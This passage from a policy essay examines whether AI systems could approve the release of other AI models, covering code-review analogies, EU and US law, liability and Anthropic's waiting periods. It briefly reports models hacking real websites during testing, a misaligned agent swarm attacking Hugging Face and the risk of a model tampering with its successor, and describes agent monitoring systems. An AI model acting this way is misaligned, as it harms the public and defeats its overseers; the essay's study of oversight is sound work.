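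Automated approval of code relies heavily on being able to reverse approved changes. Wang writes that the Claude Code team moved most code reading to machines but also invested in making mistakes fast and easy to undo. Staff can switch off a new feature, which goes first to Anthropic's employees and then gradually to customers. If a build breaks, the team reverts it.

Between June and September, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The lower rate is a real improvement, but the total number of mistakes may still have risen. For example, if 1,000 changes with a revert rate of 5% become 2,000 with a rate of 3%, the number of reverts rises from 50 to 60. A software team can accept that, since each revert causes little trouble and the team now has twice as much new code. But if automated approval let a developer release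 twice as many models, the people exposed to them would care more about the number of dangerous releases than the rate.

Gradual release also works less well for models than for code. New code is first used internally, where a fault does limited damage. Internal use of a powerful model is already a deployment, and perhaps the most dangerous one if the model writes code for its successors or can reach the developer's own systems. A small group of employees can't safely try the model first unless the developer restricts what it can do during the trial.

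Because missed bugs are cheap to fix, makers of code reviewers can afford to let some through. In their work on code review, Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted that theirs would find somewhat fewer bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since engineers ignore a noisy tool. They want a comment to appear only when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. In symbols, the reviewer should raise a concern if

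*p* · *S* > *V* + (1 − *p*) · *F*,

where *p* is the chance that the concern is correct, *S* what the company saves if it is, *V* the cost of having a person check it, and *F* the further cost of a false alarm. Suppose that *V* and *F* are each one hour of work. If a typical bug would cost 20 hours, the reviewer should speak up when *p* is above roughly 10%. If the fault would cost 20,000 hours, it should do so when *p* is above 0.01%.

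A concern with a 1% chance of being correct is noise in a code review, but it is a good reason to delay releasing a model that could be dangerous. A developer that adapted its code reviewer to approve models would have to make it report unlikely concerns that it now leaves out, and then deal with the many false alarms that followed. When engineers react to a comment from OpenAI's reviewer, the reaction is positive more than 80% of the time, but this is partly because the reviewer leaves out unlikely concerns, so the adapted reviewer would also need new tests.

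Auto-review focuses mainly on stopping actions that are hard to reverse and lets routine ones through, which is a sensible place to draw the line. Under the same principle, an AI system could approve the deployment of an update that runs on the developer's own servers, reaches a small share of customers at first and leaves the old version ready to take over. People would still decide whether to release a model that the public can download, since nobody can undo that.

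### How soon a failure shows

A broken build fails within minutes, and a bad change to a live service usually causes complaints within days. Meta can therefore block an automated job soon after it causes trouble, and the Claude Code team can watch its revert and incident rates as it reduces human review. Wang treats these rates as the guardrail. If they rise, repairs take up the time people saved on review.

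Even for code, the guardrail misses some faults. Adams and colleagues note that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and that when several changes land close together it can be hard to tell which one caused the damage. Both companies also recognise that engineers learn how a system works partly by reviewing colleagues' code, and that the loss of this learning would not appear in the figures for years. Adams and colleagues think the benefits currently outweigh this loss because RADAR handles changes from which people would learn little, but they think this may change as it takes on more.

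Harm from a model can take much longer to appear. A person who gets help with a weapon has no reason to report it, and a model that tampered with its successor might leave no sign that anyone would recognise. Anthropic only learned that its models had hacked real websites during testing when it searched its old records. Until such a failure is discovered, the release counts as a success.

If only a share *d* of failures comes to light before the developer reviews the record, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate after *n* apparently clean releases rises to about 3/(*n* · *d*). When half of all failures surface in time, 30 apparently clean releases are consistent with a failure rate as high as 20%. When only one in ten does, they are consistent with almost any failure rate. Waiting longer would raise *d*, but by then the developer would have moved on to other models, and the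 old record would be less relevant to them.

A code reviewer also has an advantage before anything goes wrong, because it can read the change. If an engineer alters twelve lines, RADAR can check whether they do anything other than remove unused code. When a developer trains a model further, billions of numbers change, and neither people nor AI systems can yet read those changes in this way. The approving system has to use tests to infer what changed, and it may not have a test for the behaviour that matters.

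Approving changes to the software and text around a model is therefore the closest match to automated code approval. Developers often edit a model's standing instructions, adjust the filters that screen its answers and update the programs that serve it to customers. A reviewer can read each edit, the developer can restore the previous version in minutes, and automated tests would quickly reveal many faults. Developers make enough of these edits to build up a record, and have made enough mistakes to train a risk score. A person would still need to approve some edits, since one careless line could switch off a safeguard, but Meta already handles this problem by keeping a list of code whose changes RADAR may not approve. A developer that wanted to try limited delegation could start with these edits, and send a random tenth of the approved ones to its officers to find out what the AI reviewer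 had missed.

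## What the law requires of whoever approves

A developer that already lets an AI system approve edits to a model's instructions might next want it to approve whole models. The developer's lawyers would probably say this is legal in most places. Legislators in Europe and the United States have decided who must be able to stop an AI system, who takes formal responsibility for it and who audits its developer, but they have written very little about who or what decides to release it.

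A law can require a human to make the decision, or require only that a named person sign for it. It can also let the company choose who decides and who signs, and hold somebody liable if the decision was wrong.

### Oversight of a system in use

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for hiring, education and border control, and AI that keeps a regulated product such as a medical device safe. The provider is usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Article 14 of the European Commission's consolidated text requires the provider to design the system so that "natural persons" (human beings) can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation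 bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Article 14 applies to AI systems in use and does not require a human to approve them. A hiring tool approved by another AI system could still comply if recruiters were able to overrule it. Even a long review by human experts would not make a tool compliant if nobody could stop it.

One paragraph of the article does require a human decision. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration and asylum. The EU's legislators required human confirmation here but wrote no such rule for approving an AI system. That is some evidence that the Act permits automated approval, though they may not have imagined it when they finished the text in 2024.

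Article 14 would apply to the approving system itself only if that system were high-risk, and it probably isn't. Approving AI models is not on the Act's list of high-risk fields. A "safety component" of a regulated product can also be high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this now means a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger them. An approving system is intended to prevent or reduce such risks, but it stays with the developer and is not part of the product. If a court disagreed, a person would have to be able to override the system's clearances, but nobody would have to decide each case.

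Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, Europe's best-known rule on automated decisions, doesn't apply either. It protects individuals from certain fully automated decisions about them, and approving a model for deployment is not a decision about any individual.

### Approval before use

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43 leaves the assessment to the provider for almost every field on the high-risk list. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are needed mainly for biometric systems that don't fully follow official standards, and for products whose own safety laws require an outside check. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that a manufacturer need not hire an outside assessor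 merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure for a provider that assesses its own system. The provider verifies its quality management, examines the technical documentation and verifies the design process. Since the provider is normally a company, it could presumably do all this with software. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", which describes the sign-off almost exactly. Like the procedure, it does not specify who must judge this.

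The Act allows a limited form of delegation. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The provider can therefore accept a range of future versions before they exist, much as the board in the earlier example did when it installed the approving system, although the provider, unlike the board, must describe the changes beforehand.

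An AI system could not be a notified body. Article 31 requires such a body to have legal personality, enough expert staff, and liability insurance unless the state bears the liability. It must also be independent of the provider's competitors, so the rival developers that Musk wants to do the testing would not qualify. A notified body's staff may use AI in their work, but if they only passed on its conclusions, the body would struggle to show that it had the "requisite competence".

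Article 47 requires the provider to draw up a signed declaration that the system meets the requirements, and to keep it for ten years. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V*, the declaration must include the signatory's name and function, and on whose behalf that person signed. But the signatory need not have examined the system, and the provider assumes responsibility rather than the signatory. A manager could probably sign a declaration based entirely on an approving system's work. She would be less exposed to blame than the people in Elish's "moral crumple zone", but she would also have little reason to read the file.

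The EU has postponed much of this. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the new timetable the most important practical change. *Article 113*, as amended, now sets the following dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Rules for notified bodies; duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models; conformity assessment and signed declaration | 2 August 2026 |
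| Requirements for high-risk systems in listed fields, including human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| The same requirements for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The duties to assess and declare conformity are not in the postponed sections, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 47* still gives August 2026 for the declaration. These duties have little practical effect yet, because the requirements a provider would assess its system against do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

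### General-purpose models

Models such as Claude and GPT fall mainly under a different part of the Act. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole, and report serious incidents, but they do not need a licence to release them. The European Commission (2025) published a code of practice, which it describes as voluntary, on how developers can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

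A developer that signs the code must write down how it will determine whether a risk is acceptable, normally using measurable tiers of capability, and must add a safety margin. It may proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The code, like Article 9, does not specify who determines this. The written criteria would also give an AI system that approves others part of what it needs to apply a rule instead of using discretion.

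The code would make automated approval visible to regulators. For each model, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, usually by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the developer must explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders contributed. The developer must also describe how the model has helped to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so a developer that used one of its commercial models as an approving system would have to disclose that.

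People, not AI systems, must still hold certain posts. Under the code, a developer can show that it has allocated responsibility properly by making a board committee responsible for overseeing the risks, senior executives for managing them, and at least one other executive, who does not run research or products, for monitoring them. The code therefore comes close to the arrangement in which a chair answers for the approving system without deciding each case.

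The start date for the AI Office's full enforcement role remained 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model, but the Commission can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

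American states have focused on making developers explain how they manage risk. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model, but the law doesn't require a human to make that decision.

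California requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. A developer would break the law if its framework gave the deployment decision to the chief executive but it quietly let an AI system decide instead. It could lawfully automate the decision by amending the framework and publishing the change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

This fits the approach that *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds in SB 53. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to verify what they claim. The legislature wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". The law does not settle whether a company takes due care when it leaves the decision to software.

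New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same model. DLA Piper (2026) sees the laws of California, New York and Illinois as an emerging national standard for transparency. The New York act also appears to leave developers free to choose who or what approves a release.

Illinois goes further by requiring each large developer to retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other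 and that the developer must publish a summary of the audit report. The auditor can also see unredacted documents.

An AI system could hardly be the third party, because a developer cannot retain something that cannot enter into a contract. The law would probably let an audit firm have AI do most of the work, although auditing standards may require a qualified person to take responsibility for the conclusions. The firm might even be able to use the developer's own model, since an ordinary subscription might not count as a financial interest in the developer, but the audit could then miss the same faults the developer missed.

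The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether a particular model is safe enough. A developer could also release dozens of models between audits. Employees might notice a bad release sooner. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting channel that large developers must maintain, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. An engineer who thought an AI system had approved a dangerous model could use this channel to reach the board. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

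LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists a duty to publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. At the company where customers were using a new model by three in the morning, software would have had to publish that report too.

### A federal power to block releases

None of these state laws makes a developer wait for permission to deploy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for a federal law modelled on aviation regulation. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter deployment. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and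 inspects. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time. Amodei welcomed President Trump's executive order on AI as an incremental step. In November, the Carnegie report still described the federal government as grappling with these questions.

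Amodei's outline differs from aviation law in what happens if officials do nothing. A new airliner cannot enter service until the FAA approves it. Under the outline, the government could block a model after compulsory testing, but the model might be released if officials did not act. Legislators would have to choose between requiring approval before release and giving officials only the power to veto it.

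The outline also doesn't require the tester or the official to be human. An agency as short of experts as the FAA was with Boeing might use an AI system because it would be cheaper than hiring more engineers. In the same essay, Amodei urges drug regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. Under those standards, AI could produce evidence, but the regulator would still decide whether to approve the drug.

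If a public agency used an AI system to approve other AI systems, officials would probably remain answerable for its decisions. The Australian Government's *Accountability* guidance, for example, advises agencies to ensure that the agency or the relevant decision-maker "remains responsible and accountable" for a decision that involves AI. It recommends considering whether the decision-maker can override the system, what they need to know to oversee it, and what records they will keep of their reasoning when a decision calls for discretion. The guidance only asks agencies to consider these measures, and it does not always require a named person to be responsible, because the agency itself can be.

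Australian courts have also considered whether a computer can make an official decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man received a computer-generated letter that seemed to let him settle his tax debt without paying the interest. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had not decided to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to. By this reasoning, if a statute gave an official the power to approve AI models, an AI system's approval might have no legal effect. Parliament can change that, and Australia's social security law already treats a computer program's decision as the decision of the department's secretary.

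### Certifiers and chief executives

The clearest requirement for a human decision-maker comes from ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. The 2012 edition requires the certifier to assign at least one person to make each certification decision. That person must not have taken part in the evaluation, and must work for the certifier, or a body it controls, as an employee or under contract. The certifier must keep authority over the decision and responsibility for it. At least one person must also review the evaluation results, and the same person may make the decision.

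Under the standard, an AI system could run the tests and write them up, but an organisation that let it issue the certificate would not comply. The standard does not prevent a person from approving the AI system's results without checking them. It is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an accreditation body requires it. But if the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or a future regulator, adopted it for certifying models, a person would have to make each certification decision.

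American financial law attaches more duties and penalties to a signature. When Enron and WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002, senior executives said they had not known the accounts were false. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made that defence harder. A listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify that they have reviewed every annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They must also certify that they are responsible for the internal controls used to keep them informed, and that they have evaluated how well some of these work. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the act was wilful.

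Under the act, executives answer every quarter for a system that approves thousands of transactions, without approving each one themselves. This offers a template for a developer that wants to automate its sign-off. A similar law for AI could require the chief executive to certify every quarter that she had tested the approving system, read a sample of its clearances and told the board about its known failures. She would still be responsible if the system cleared a dangerous model without her knowledge.

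The threat of prison applies only to people who know that a report is false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule, was acquitted in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. An executive who honestly trusted an AI system's approval would have even less to fear. The rule would deter her from lying or hiding a known fault, but not from trusting the system too much.

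Now that Anthropic is a listed company, Amodei will have to certify its accounts in this way, but no American law requires him to certify that the risk from its models is acceptable.

### Who pays for a false clearance

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case, shows that a company cannot easily avoid responsibility for its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot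 was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning would probably apply to an approving system. If the system falsely wrote that a model's safeguards had stopped every attack, and a hospital bought the model because of that statement, the developer could not blame the system. SB 53 similarly forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

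A stranger's position is much less certain. Suppose an approving system wrongly clears a model, someone uses the model to attack a water supply, and people fall ill. The victims bought nothing from the developer and relied on none of its statements. In most countries they would have to show that the developer was negligent and that its negligence caused their illness, even though a criminal acted in between.

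Automation could make negligence harder to prove. An employer must usually pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, so if a safety officer had skimmed the test record, her carelessness would count against the company. The law does not treat software as an employee that can be careless, so the victims would have to show that people at the company were negligent in choosing, testing or supervising the approving system. If the system judged evidence as well as the best human panel, the developer could argue that relying on it was reasonable. The victims may therefore lose in court even if there is no responsibility gap and they know which company to blame.

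The effect on the developer's incentives could be large. Let *p* be the chance that a clearance leads to a disaster, *L* the harm to other people, *q* the chance that the victims win their case, and *A* the most that the company could pay. Its expected bill is

*p* · *q* · min(*L*, *A*).

In an invented example, *p* is 1 in 1,000, the harm is $50 billion, the developer could pay at most $20 billion, and the victims would have a 50% chance of winning in court. The expected harm is $50 million and the developer's expected bill is $10 million, so the developer bears a fifth of the risk it creates. If an approving system halved *p* but cut the victims' chance of winning to 10%, the expected harm would fall to $25 million and the expected bill to $1 million. The public would be safer, but the developer would bear only a twenty-fifth of the risk and would have less reason to pay for further improvements.

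State penalties do little to correct this. California's attorney general enforces the civil penalty under SB 53, which is capped at $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The money does not go to victims. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York acts appear to expressly bar private lawsuits, while California lets covered employees sue over retaliation. Injured people would have to rely on ordinary injury law.

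Liability without fault would avoid the problem. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Victims would not need to show who approved the model or how. They would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused their injury, although courts may presume these when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can usually escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. A developer might offer its approving system's clean verdict as evidence of that, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give it.

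If an outside body ran the approving system, victims might sue that body too, especially if the developer was bankrupt. The closest precedent is the scandal over the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone and went into liquidation in 2010. Patients sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had approved PIP's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to inspect products or make unannounced visits, but must act on signs that something is wrong. It left liability largely to national law. German courts rejected a patient's claim, while French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. An organisation that approved AI models in several countries could likewise be found liable in one country but not in another.

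Directors may also have to answer to shareholders. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders sued its board, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed because they had plausibly alleged that the directors made no real effort to monitor aircraft safety. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, not to the victims' families. A board that let an AI system approve deployments and never asked for its record would run a similar risk.

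Legislators could close much of the gap by treating every clearance as the act of a named officer, as Australia does with automated social security decisions, and by making the company liable for a false clearance even if no one was negligent. Victims would then know whom to sue. But the officer would be answerable for decisions the system made without her, so the law would also have to give her the power to suspend the system.

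## Whether the pace of development leaves time for a human decision

Making an officer answerable for every clearance does little good if she has no time to read the evidence. When new AI systems arrive faster than people can judge them, a developer can let an AI system approve them, slow down, hire more officers up to a point, or let the same officers read less. The last option is how Cigna's doctors came to sign a denial every 1.2 seconds. A shortage of time is therefore an argument for automation only if the developer can't slow down, because otherwise it is at least as good a reason to wait.

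Suppose a developer takes 100 days to build a model and another ten to decide whether to deploy it. Skipping the decision would shorten the cycle by 9%. If AI then cuts the building time to ten days while the decision still takes ten, the decision takes up half the cycle, and skipping it would double the developer's speed. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, by which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at the company.

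Officers can still keep up with decisions about whole models. At 50 clearances a year, they face about one a week, and a large developer could afford several panels working in parallel. But extra panels do little to shorten the wait for any single model, and a developer racing its competitors will want to shorten it.

### Claude's share of the work

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much of its own development AI does. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports, citing the company's stock market filing, that the share was over 90% by September. According to the filing, each engineer also contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In the second quarter the typical engineer had merged eight times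 as much, and Anthropic thought even that almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate covers all research and development, not only writing code. Leading means, roughly, that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did not run any of the measured work entirely on its own.

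IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic made the estimate. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. An AI system therefore judged how much work AI systems do, and it may share their mistakes.

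These figures don't measure how much faster new models arrive. METR studied that inside Anthropic from August to October. Globaia reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty. The twofold estimate is more useful for the sign-off. An officer who had one model to judge each week would now have two, which is a real strain but far less than a 45-fold increase.

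Her task may also be getting harder for reasons other than the number of models. The team behind Anthropic's coding tool says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the tool's code any more, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). As AI does more of the building, officers who ask the builders how a system works may get less complete answers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that existing data may not show whether oversight can keep up. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

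### Why internal deployment is the urgent case

A new model is useful to its developer on the day training ends. Before customers can use it, the developer has to prepare a product and the filters that screen its answers, which leaves time for people to decide whether to release it. Using the model to help develop its successor takes much less preparation. By the time the officers meet to discuss a public release, the model may have written much of the code that will train the next one.

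A false clearance at this stage is hard to correct. Customers and regulators can't warn about problems in a model they have never seen. If the developer withdraws the model, the code and training data the model produced remain, and someone has to find out which parts to distrust. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

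About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. This scale adds to the urgency, because a model that replaced the one behind those agents could do a great deal in a week.

### A waiting period for new models

In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. Under his proposal, a significantly more capable model could not help improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. He suggested an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He compared the wait to a "control rod", the device that slows a nuclear reactor.

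Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic may use the model for safety and security work during those days, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

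Anthropic also put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. News accounts disagree about what was delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to a model's release, but Amodei's own paragraph, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, confirms that it was pretraining.

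In Amodei's essay, the six-week delay applies to pretraining. It is easy to confuse with two delays to deployment that the essay also describes: the pause in general releases, and limits on the internal use of one model while Anthropic tested it further and strengthened its monitoring. The difference matters here because delaying pretraining postpones the creation of a candidate system, whereas the other two delays hold back systems that the company had already built.

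### Fourteen days

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the trial so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop AI after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress halts during each 14-day wait. The trial would then delay that point by 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

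His estimate is generous to Anthropic, because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, allow for this and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the same wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Both analyses use forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, the group for which Lifland writes, so neither independently confirms the other.

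Häggström is right that 14 days is far too short if the aim is to gain years for alignment research. Lifland, who welcomes the trial as useful practice, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary and would probably require an agreement with China. A sign-off needs less time, because the officer can decide without solving alignment. She has to read the evidence on one model and be free to refuse it, and two weeks helps with that even if it hardly changes the date of superintelligence.

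The time available may still be too short. The records of Anthropic's evaluations with unintended internet access would take 11,750 hours to read. A developer would need 147 readers to finish in 14 days, assuming ten working days of eight hours each. To finish in 90 days it would need 23 readers, which a large company could staff.

### Waiting alone

The usual objection to any delay is that rivals will not wait. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads but not produce the wider deliberation that is missing. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that it will not slow frontier development on its own, and that it will lose to its rivals unless AI starts improving AI.

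In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley puts illustrative numbers on this reasoning. Suppose a careful company believes the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it builds powerful AI quickly and 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then seem to make a good outcome less likely. This conclusion depends on the company's belief that it would do better than its competitors, and each of them may believe the same of itself. The argument is also about abandoning development, and a company can wait briefly for a sign-off without doing so.

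The objection is stronger when the delay is longer. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would set a developer back about two weeks on the way to automated research, which a leader could often accept without losing its lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back about two months and might use up the whole lead, so it is reasonable to ask for a law that binds every competitor. Chinese developers would remain outside that law, but Amodei estimates that they are as much as six to twelve months behind.

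Anthropic's delays are also evidence that waiting is possible. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delays. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously react badly.

Governments could slow development in a way that spares the officers some decisions. They could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power and expects that, given the state of the science, officials who block individual models will face contested judgement calls. Those calls are a form of sign-off, whereas a limit on computing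 power would reduce the number of new models without anyone having to decide which are safe.

### What the time would be for

A waiting period bars a model from working on its successor for a number of days, but it doesn't require anyone to read anything about the model. If the model may start that work as soon as the period ends, the arrangement is closer to a veto than an approval, because the work goes ahead unless someone stops it. Amodei's proposed law would separately require companies to assess a model's risks each time they begin to train it or deploy it internally. The waiting period would make human approval more meaningful if it ended only when a named person had read that assessment and accepted the risk.

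The developer may otherwise spend the wait running more automated tests. Some of these would be valuable, but each adds to a record that people already struggle to read. Anthropic's risk reports and descriptions of its models run to hundreds of pages. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A developer could close the record halfway through the wait, leaving the officers the remaining days to read it and ask for the underlying transcripts. If a later test found something serious, the wait would start again.

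Waiting is most useful for work that more computers cannot speed up. Laboratory trials with human participants take weeks, and so does watching a model work on a long project. In September Amodei wrote that pacing should give companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that the companies have done so. Evaluators embedded in the company could start before training ends, but they too need time with the finished model.

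The exemption for safety work lets a new model help with safety research during the 14 days, which could include writing tests or analysing results for its own clearance. A developer should keep the model out of that work, for the same reason that an auditor may not check books it has kept. Some research advances both safety and capability. Anthropic counted such research as capability work when it measured how it divides its computing power, and the same rule would suit the waiting period.

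### Stopping quickly and clearing slowly

Sometimes a human decision would come too late. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over large numbers of computers across the internet. It would be reckless to wait for an officer to read the evidence before stopping such a swarm.

Anthropic already automates this kind of refusal. Software screens each action of its internal agents beforehand, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to KSL. That is over 21,000 blocks in a month, or about one every two minutes. No staff could screen that many actions in time, and an agent blocked by mistake usually just has to try again. A second system reviews what agents have already done. IT之家 reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further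 checks and passes only the 50 or so most serious to people.

The same reasoning can justify the automatic withdrawal of a whole system. Let *p* be the chance that a running system is dangerous, *h* the harm it does per day if it is, and *b* the benefit it brings per day if it isn't. Stopping it while people investigate is better than letting it run if

*p* · *h* > (1 − *p*) · *b*.

The length of the investigation doesn't affect whether software should stop a system in the meantime, because the expected harm from leaving it running and the expected benefit lost by stopping it both grow in proportion to that length. If a dangerous system would do $1 billion of harm a day and a safe one would bring $1 million of benefit a day, software should stop the system once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds about 0.1%.

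A candidate system that is waiting for clearance is not yet doing any harm, so the calculation changes. Suppose that a human review takes *t* days and catches a share *c* of unsafe candidates, and that a false clearance does harm *L* on average. The review is worth its delay if

*p* · *c* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *b* · *t*.

In the earlier example, 2 of the 982 models that the approving system cleared were unsafe, so *p* is about 0.2%. If a careful officer's 14-day review catches half of such models, and each day of delay costs $1 million, the review is worth its cost when a false clearance would do more than about $14 billion of harm on average. An office assistant would do far less harm than that. A model with a one in ten chance of causing $200 billion of harm would exceed the threshold.

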